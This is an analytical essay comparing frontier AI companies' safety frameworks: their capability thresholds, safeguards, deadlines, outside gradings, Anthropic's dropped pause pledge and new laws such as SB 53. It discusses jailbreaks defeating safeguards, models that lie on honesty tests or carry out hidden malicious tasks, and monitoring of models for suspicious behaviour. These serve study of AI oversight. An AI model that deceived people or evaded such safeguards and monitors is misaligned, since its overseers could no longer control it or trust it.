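Anthropic's plan for automated research combines very different kinds of goals. One has a clear test, since Anthropic's own staff must become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. Another is an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research into security, but it could complete that research, find that the ideas do not work, and have model weights no safer than before.

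According to a footnote, the middle column only summarizes other parts of the policy and related documents, so "we will" there is not necessarily a promise. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic will report whether it achieves these goals and will try not to lower one merely because it has missed it.

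Anthropic's firmest deadlines are for reports. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and the decisions that follow from it.

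Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. At least one outside reviewer must see each part of the report, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers can disagree publicly, but the policy does not let them stop a release.

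Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that future models would need. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. The arguments called for in the current table are harder for an outsider to check than the existence of a control, because even honest experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

### Meta and G42: pass marks and earlier deadlines

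Until April 2026, Meta's instruction was "Stop" for models at its Critical level and "Do not release" for models at its High level. The instructions are now "Develop with Mitigations" at Critical and "Deploy with mitigations" at High. At either level, Meta may release the model once it has defined, implemented and validated mitigations that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides.

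The old and new rules for High may not differ much in practice, because a company told not to release a model would probably work on the safeguards and ask again. The change at Critical is larger. Meta's table now allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before development continues, which sounds stricter. Meta does not explain which rule it would apply.

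Meta's framework requires stronger access controls and protection against theft for High models. Oddly, for the more dangerous Critical models, Meta promises such controls only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a condition it does not attach to High models.

However, Meta is the only one of the four companies that publishes a numerical pass mark for safeguards. Its example uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier models.

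The second figure is low. A model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack and still pass. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried the same question three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

Attempts are not really independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, and one unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Even so, Meta's number can at least be compared with the far higher bar in METR's specimen policy, which is that testers should find no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours.

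Meta also publishes example limits for misaligned behaviour, including a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. These limits apply once a model can reliably do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a hidden malicious task alongside the one a user requested.

Under Meta's framework, a model that passes the simple hacking tests counts as High in cyber until Meta has finished the harder ones. The planned deployment cannot go ahead in the meantime, so Meta cannot postpone the restriction by testing slowly.

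G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, pairs its thresholds with levels of deployment and security protection that should be in place before a model reaches them. The other companies mostly set later deadlines, tied to release or further development. OpenAI, for example, starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but does not have to finish by the time it crosses. G42's approach is better suited to security, because a model can be stolen before it is released. But it depends on good forecasts, since a model that improved faster than expected could reach the threshold before the protections were ready.

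### The frameworks side by side

The table uses the parts of a complete rule as its columns. "Blank" means that the framework has no entry.

| Threshold | Response named | Deadline | Standard of adequacy | Who decides | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security practices; process for choosing safeguards in biology and cyber | Before deployment; security during development | "Sufficiently minimize" | Chief executive or delegate | No deployment |
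| OpenAI, Critical | Blank, still to be "specified" | During development | Blank, "a Critical standard" | The same | "Halt further development" |
| Google DeepMind, misuse CCLs | Security level 2+; process ending in a safety case | Before external release; security before further development | "Acceptable level" | "Appropriate governance function" | No external release; then blank |
| Google DeepMind, research CCLs | Security level 3 or 4; process ending in a safety case | The same, and before "high-risk" internal use | "Acceptable level" | The same | No release or high-risk internal use; then blank |
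| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | ASL-3 protections | In place already | "At least as robust" as the first classifiers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Blank |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | ASL-3 strength for more uses; advice to policymakers | Blank | "At least as strong" as ASL-3 | The same | Blank |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Blank | The same | Blank |
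| Anthropic, automated research | Research, logging, testing and Risk Reports | Set for reports; otherwise blank | Clear for some goals only | The same | Delay, but only in certain competitive situations |
| Meta, High | Access controls; process for choosing mitigations | Before deployment | "Moderate or lower", with example pass marks | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No deployment |
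| Meta, Critical | The same | Before deployment or further development | The same for deployment; "acceptable levels" for development | The same | No deployment or further development |

Every framework assigns the decision to someone inside the company, and all except DeepMind's name a specific post.

Most of the deadlines are events rather than dates. "Before release" works well as a deadline for misuse safeguards because the company controls the release and cannot miss the deadline by accident. It is too late for safeguards against theft or sabotage, which can happen before release.

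The standards are the weakest column in the table because "sufficiently", "acceptable" and "moderate" let the company decide how much risk is too much after it has built the model and can see what a delay would cost. This vagueness matters more than the missing lists of safeguards, since a company that published a firm standard could be held accountable for meeting it even if it left the choice of safeguards open.

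### Why security duties are more concrete

OpenAI's framework most clearly sets firmer requirements for security than for deployment. OpenAI describes its deployment safeguards as "illustrative" but introduces its security practices with "We will require". These practices include multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock staff to respond to intrusions, multi-person approval for changes to critical systems, and regular external audits. Google DeepMind likewise specifies a security level for every critical capability level (CCL) but only a procedure for deployment. In Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, SL4 is the closest thing to a fixed security level.

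One reason is that model weights are files, and companies have spent decades learning to protect valuable files from theft. OpenAI can cite established standards such as ISO 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security. The same security measures also work whether the model is good at biology or at hacking.

Deployment safeguards have to fit the model, the product and the user. A filter for questions about pathogens won't stop a model from breaking into networks, and a cyber filter that blocks every question about software flaws would also block the people who fix them. Attackers also keep inventing new jailbreaks. DeepMind describes deployment mitigations as more "iterative" and more dependent on the particular level, and gives this as its reason for using a procedure.

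Security also takes longer to fix. A company can add a filter to a model already on sale, but it cannot recall stolen weights, and rebuilding a data centre takes far longer than retraining a filter. The company therefore has to choose its security measures earlier, so it can also describe them earlier.

Concrete duties can still be weak. OpenAI lists security practices without naming the attacker they should stop, so it could carry out every one and still lose its weights to a capable state. A RAND level specifies the attacker but leaves the practices open. The best rule would name an attacker, set a minimum list of controls, and require a test in which outsiders try to break in. Meta is the exception to the general pattern, since it publishes numbers for refusals but describes its security mainly as "heightened access controls".

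### When a safeguard fails after release

Suppose a month after a model launches, someone publishes a jailbreak that lets any user bypass its biology safeguards. The company had met its deadline and approved its safety case, but the case no longer holds.

Under its framework, OpenAI would check the information and review whether its safeguards were still sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group could handle the case urgently. Google DeepMind might revise its safety case and would send any important change to the governance function. Anthropic would have to keep its protections as strong as before, and would report noteworthy lapses, generally in a later Risk Report. If the failure led to a major incident, Meta would promptly update the report it published with the model.

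None of the four companies promises to restrict or withdraw the model while engineers repair the safeguard. They have reason to avoid an automatic shutdown, because engineers can often fix a jailbreak quickly and millions of people may be using the model for harmless work. A narrower rule would avoid most of that disruption. For example, if a company hadn't fixed the jailbreak within seven days, it could answer detailed questions about pathogens only for vetted researchers until the repair had passed an outside test.

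## What outside reviewers found missing

The gaps in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta also appear in outside assessments, some of which cover many more companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

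A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0% for it, one that gives sparse details gets 25%, and one that describes it well with minor gaps gets 75%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher initially scored the practices under three of the headings, another scored those under governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, and they suggest that low scores may be natural in a field with much less experience than aviation.

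METR compared the same twelve companies in December 2025, but checked only whether each framework contains a given element. The table shows some of its results next to the SaferAI scores.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
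| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

METR also found that all twelve frameworks describe some deployment safeguards, including the three with no capability thresholds. The criticism that companies name dangerous capability levels but say nothing about safeguards is therefore wrong if taken literally, though the levels and safeguards are often poorly connected.

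### How well thresholds connect to safeguards

Stelling and colleagues grade that connection under risk analysis. In their ideal framework, a company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. It then pairs each capability threshold with a standard for safeguards, explains why meeting it keeps the risk within the tolerance, and promises to stop if it cannot meet the standard.

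| What the framework should do | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| State a risk tolerance | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
| Put a number on the standard for misuse safeguards | 10% | None higher |
| Show that each pair of threshold and standard keeps risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%, six companies at 10% or below |
| Halt development if the safeguards fall short | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, 50% | Eight companies at 25% or below |

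No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closest by putting numbers on severe harm, but it did not say how likely that harm would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable. DeepMind received its 50% mainly for explaining why it recommends a particular security level at each CCL.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 50% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 75%, the combined score would be 62.5%, while the companies' own averages would be 25% and 42.5%. Across all 65 criteria the combined score is 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

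Copying each other's best practices would help companies much less with connecting thresholds to safeguards. Combined, the best practices score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear plants, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. They also warn that some of the best practices come from companies outside the frontier, and that these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

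The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and each decided how to weigh the evidence. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks but each received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework either, each received an F.

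### Five separate faults

A single score doesn't show which part of a rule is missing. The reviewers' findings fall into five types of fault, which the table illustrates with sentences from an invented framework.

| Fault | A sentence with this fault |
|---|---|
| No response named | "A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen has reached Level 3." |
| No standard | "At Level 3, we will filter dangerous requests." |
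| No deadline | "At Level 3, we will install filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests." |
| No fallback | "We will install these filters before we release a Level 3 model." |
| Threshold too vague | "A model that gives meaningful help to dangerous people has reached Level 3." |

xAI is the clearest case of a company that names no response. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed the 2025 frameworks, it found that xAI mentioned safety training and filters but did not say how any threshold would trigger or change them. By June 2026 xAI had not published a new framework, and the institute's panel called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

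The 2025 review found narrower gaps at two other companies. Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards that its higher thresholds required, and Meta had no safeguard standards to match its thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer has that gap, although for novel weapons it promises only ASL-3-strength protections. The finding about Meta was too sweeping, because Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for describing security at each level, such as limiting access to a Critical model to a small number of experts. They gave it only 10% for its standard for misuse safeguards. They also found that Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere listed safeguards without saying which applied at which level.

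The second fault, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the AI Lab Watch scorecard, is that OpenAI's rewritten framework lists possible safeguards but not the level of assurance they must provide. Monitoring would match an item on the list whether it caught 60% or 99% of dangerous conversations.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75%, the highest score of any company, for describing what its misuse safeguards should achieve. The safeguards should resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and restrict some access to vetted users. This score and the earlier criticism can both be right, because OpenAI can explain what each safeguard is for without saying how well it has to work. The same graders gave OpenAI 10% on security because it did not state how much protection would be enough. G42 scored 90% on security and DeepMind 75%.

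The finding that no company put a real number on its misuse safeguards seems slightly unfair to xAI. Under its 2025 framework, xAI's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute counts this as a risk threshold, but the limit applies to a model with its safeguards on, so it is also a standard for the safeguards. Meta published pass marks for refusals later, in April 2026.

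The reviewers wrote less about deadlines. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule, while Anthropic scored 100%, but a testing schedule doesn't set a deadline for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues come closest to addressing such a deadline when they discuss loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all described work on safeguards against misaligned models, but it was unclear whether any of that work had to be finished before a model came close to the dangerous level.

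The 2026 index adds an example of late testing, OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use". Any danger from that use would have arisen before the testing was finished. The index also describes a voluntary Chinese standard for AI risk management that calls for treatment plans with responsibilities, timelines and priorities. These are close to the mitigation plans missing from many Western frameworks, but none of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a framework.

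METR found no conditions for halting development at Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless put xAI among the four best companies on fallbacks, because it said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. METR's answer seems better, because "may" leaves xAI free to do nothing, and shutting down a system is different from halting the development of the next one.

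A Future of Life Institute report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, and one panellist thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

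The four retreats differ in seriousness. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, whereas OpenAI's framework still requires a halt at Critical. The panel objected to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' releases. OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, if it discloses the adjustment publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the competitors'. The clause is a loophole because OpenAI itself judges the risk and compares the safeguards, but it weakens the framework less than dropping the halt would.

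The last fault, a threshold too vague to trigger anything, is the most widespread. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. In September 2025, DeepMind made its threshold for accelerated AI research vaguer by replacing an example, doubling the pace of 2020–2024, with a reference to "historical rates". In the same revision, it merged two cyber thresholds into one.

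*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects that companies often don't say whether they have a novice or an expert attacker in mind. This fairly describes the cyber thresholds at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. The paper also objects that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI, so each small increase in danger looks acceptable. This second objection applies less to DeepMind's misuse thresholds and OpenAI's High threshold for biology, whose baselines exclude today's AI.

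Anterola and colleagues explain how vagueness at one company can put pressure on others to loosen their triggers. Companies often rely on private tests, so an outsider cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company with a loose trigger can then release models sooner while claiming to be as careful as its rivals.

The 2026 index urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. But a quantitative threshold can still be far too lenient. For example, xAI's limit for loss of control is that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test that Meta also uses. Anyone with the test could check whether a model meets that limit, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

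### How much the gradings can show

All these reviews mainly grade what companies wrote, and a company can do better or worse than its framework. xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where companies usually report them. A grader who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for the promise. A company with strict private procedures but a short public document would get a lower grade than its practices deserve.

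Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standard external audit exists. An earlier study of voluntary AI commitments found that companies kept some of them much better than others. So there is little evidence on whether a company that scores 34% behaves more safely than one that scores 20%.

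The choice of criteria also affects how companies rank. Anthropic's narrow overall lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. On risk analysis, which covers what a threshold triggers, OpenAI led with 28%, followed by Meta with 27%. Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI tied at 21%, even though the Future of Life Institute's panel considered xAI's thresholds practically empty. Meta finished one point ahead of DeepMind overall, but AI Lab Watch, which assesses conduct and research as well as frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

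Two of the gradings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel chose the grades. A gap that both found is therefore less strongly confirmed than if two separate investigations had found it. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they graded G42 generously.

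Some plans are more specific than their public versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2025 Anthropic kept a list of particular weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared it only with selected organizations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. A threshold that looks vague to the public may therefore be clear to the people applying it. There is a good reason to keep such a list private, since attackers could learn from it which kinds of help matter most, but that reason doesn't apply to a deadline or to the name of the person who decides.

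The documents have also changed since the graders read them. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and a version of Meta's framework that still said "Stop" at Critical. The 2026 index covers the April versions of both, but Anthropic has since revised its policy again. The index can also omit details that were in the documents it covers. Its entry on Meta's biological safeguards, for example, mentions refusal tests but not their pass marks.

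The companies don't appear to have responded publicly to their grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed the Future of Life Institute's survey for the 2026 index, but that was before the panel graded them. The closest to a reply is Anthropic's long public explanation of why it dropped its promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic for giving reasons, which they could not find for several of the changes that DeepMind and xAI made.

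## What can bind a company to its response

The outside reviewers assume that a company should decide on its response before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic assumed the same until February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause and argued that a fixed response can do harm. Evidence supports both positions, and which is stronger depends largely on the kind of danger and how far away it is.

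### The case for deciding in advance

Suppose a company expects its next model to earn $40 million a week, and the model turns out to need biological filters that take ten weeks to build. If the company has promised not to launch without them, starting late could cost it ten weeks of sales, or $400 million, so its staff have a strong reason to start at the first alert and finish by launch day. Without the promise, nobody has to start early. The company may then finish the model before it has any filters, and have to decide how much safety is enough with $400 million at stake.

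Anthropic reports that its policy had roughly this effect at ASL-3. It says it developed better classifiers to comply with the standard, and that the policy made clear to a growing staff that the safeguards mattered. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite that removed the pause promise, agrees. He thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

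A stated response also lets outsiders check compliance, as long as its wording is more definite than "sufficiently minimize". If a company promises filters, for example, anyone can ask at launch whether they are in place.

### Where a fixed response goes wrong

The most common objection is that nobody can know the right safeguards years in advance. Anthropic began its policy when language models were essentially chat programs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and the detailed levels worked much better. According to Karnofsky, preparation for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the earlier work because the goals were daunting and abstract. Staff could pursue long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

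Even a requirement that a company can meet may direct effort to the wrong place. At ASL-3, Anthropic worked hard to prevent theft of its model weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

This objection is strong for dangers several model generations away but weak for those the next model may pose. It also applies mainly to the choice of safeguard. A company can promise not to launch a model until an outside team has tried and failed to break its filter, even if it does not yet know which filter will work in 2028. It can name the person who decides, the deadline and the fallback just as early.

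A harsh response can also distort the assessment that triggers it. In the example above, a finding that the model has reached the threshold costs at most $400 million. If the required safeguard took 100 weeks instead of ten, the same finding could cost $4 billion, and the people running the tests would know that. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a perverse incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. One remedy is a milder response. Another is to keep the response but have someone who wouldn't lose money from the finding decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

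### Whether a lone pause helps

The objection that mattered most at Anthropic is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the others may take the lead, and the careful company may lose the money, staff and influence it would have used to make AI safer.

How far this is true depends on whether rivals' models replace the risk or add to it. In the case of misuse, they often replace it. A criminal who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help, so withholding the second achieves little.

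Loss of control is different, because each company's model is a separate source of danger. Suppose one company runs a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe caused by its own misaligned model, and a second company runs the same chance independently. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 2%

The second company nearly doubles the danger, and it cannot use the first as an excuse. It could still argue that continuing to compete lets it do research that lowers everyone's risk, but it would have to support that claim about benefits separately.

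The case against a company pausing alone also depends on the pause being long and its rivals being close. A delay of several years to build security against the most capable states might change who leads the industry, but a ten-week delay to finish a filter probably won't.

### What disclosure can do by itself

Some thresholds trigger only a report or an outside review, but Karnofsky argues that even these requirements change behaviour. He says that after Anthropic published its account of the ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues who wanted to change a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Having to explain changes gives some protection against safeguards quietly getting weaker.

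Reporting is less useful against a decision that the company is prepared to defend in public. Williams and Freund doubt that a report justifying deployment despite a finding of unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause. A report can prompt action only if a reader, such as a regulator, a large customer or the company's own board, has the power and the will to act.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge worked

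Anthropic's 2023 policy tied each AI Safety Level (ASL) to a set of required safeguards. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply, according to an earlier exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The pause would last until the safeguards were ready, so if the next model needed ASL-3 security that was three months from completion, Anthropic would have had to wait three months.

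The pledge had an escape clause, which became wider over time, according to Williams and Freund. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly malicious developer was moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

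The written pledge was therefore conditional, but many people took it to be firm, and some Anthropic staff encouraged that belief. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast.

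### Why version 3.0 dropped it

In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic says that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would "set the pace". Anthropic had not yet faced that situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It said that the evidence on biological risk was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. RAND describes SL5, its highest security level, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was certain to comply, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose.

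Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year, although he had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's account of if-then commitments. He says the main aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he says, was never a central aim. In the political climate of 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone could specify them in advance.

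Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, but objects that people had relied on it. Many who worried about AI had treated the policy as a compromise that let Anthropic carry on for now because it would have to pause if it failed to meet its own conditions. In his view there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also thinks the change goes well beyond the old escape clause, which applied when a rival was already creating the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic could be the first company to cross a threshold and still carry on.

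That is too sweeping, because Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But he is close to right about the higher thresholds. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could justify weakening them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

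Their first reaction to the new policy was negative, but they came to see it as the best of three unattractive options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could, as it did, drop the pledge openly and offer something in return. They thought the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap added significant value, and were glad that the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain level of ability.

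The policy requires board approval in one situation. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models already make the world dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors, and the company says it will acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These measures make a careless decision harder, but everyone who must give approval is part of Anthropic's own governance.

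Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost. Anthropic paused a release in November 2026, after it had met its automated-research threshold.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Part of the old pledge survives in an appendix to version 3.0. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold, and applies only in certain competitive situations:

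| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
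| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

There is a large gap between the first two rows. Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, and only two can show that their models are safe enough. Anthropic is not in the lead and the third rival is not careful, so neither promise to delay applies. A lack of evidence also releases Anthropic from both promises, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky thinks this part of the policy has little effect, good or bad.

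OpenAI's clause on rivals is narrower. It applies only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then stay more protective than that developer and share information that supports the comparison.

Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider the risk that other publicly available models already pose when it judges whether its own model's risk is acceptable. This is sensible in a single case of misuse, where the same help is already available elsewhere, but it becomes a problem when several companies reason this way about one another.

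### How two companies can talk each other down

Company A and Company B each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month, and each blocks 99% of them. Both have a rule that lets them weaken their safeguards if the result is only slightly worse than what the other company already offers, and both count one percentage point as slight. Then B finds that its filter annoys paying customers.

| Step | Company A blocks | Company B blocks | Dangerous requests answered each month |
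|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 99% | 20 |
| B loosens its filter | 99% | 98% | 30 |
| A responds | 97% | 98% | 50 |
| B responds | 97% | 96% | 70 |
| A responds | 95% | 96% | 90 |
| B responds | 95% | 94% | 110 |

Each time a company moved, it could truthfully say that its model answered only ten more dangerous requests a month than its rival's. After five such steps, the total had grown more than fivefold, to 110 a month. Neither company had broken its own rule or ever decided that this total was acceptable.

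OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer would have prevented this. With both companies at 99%, neither could have gone below the other. If B had dropped to 94% for reasons of its own, A could have followed it to 95% but no further. The condition works less well if both companies overrate their own safeguards, since each can then believe it is the more careful one. This mistake is easy to make when neither can see the other's test results.

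A fixed minimum is more reliable. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones does not depend on other companies, so a rival lowering its standards is no reason to break it. Another solution is to compare each model with what was available in a fixed year rather than with the current market, for the same reason that a fixed baseline works better for measuring uplift.

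### What the law adds

A company can rewrite a voluntary promise whenever its board agrees, and the Seoul commitments included no penalty for companies that broke them. Legislators have begun to make such promises enforceable, but they have mostly let companies decide what to promise.

| Law or code | Does it require thresholds? | Does it require a stated response? | Does it set the content? | Does it punish departure? |
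|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, of the company's choosing | Yes, in general terms | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | No | Yes, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | No | Yes, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
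| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in most cases | Yes, for each level of risk | Partly, mainly on security | Not directly, but the AI Act allows large fines |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, applies mitigations based on the results, and reviews those mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, also lists governance and cybersecurity among the required contents. California's Attorney General can enforce the law through civil penalties.

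The law therefore requires an "if" and a "then" but does not say how strict either should be. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says companies can fill in the law's requirements as they establish best practices. This flexibility can put companies that make specific commitments at greater legal risk. Suppose one company promises that its filters will stop 99% of dangerous requests before launch, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both launch with filters that stop 90%. The first has violated its framework and may have to pay a fine, while the second has probably complied.

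A company can also change its framework. Under SB 53, it has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped a pause pledge, it announced and explained the change, and it could have done much the same under SB 53. The law does make it riskier for a company to leave a published promise in place while ignoring it.

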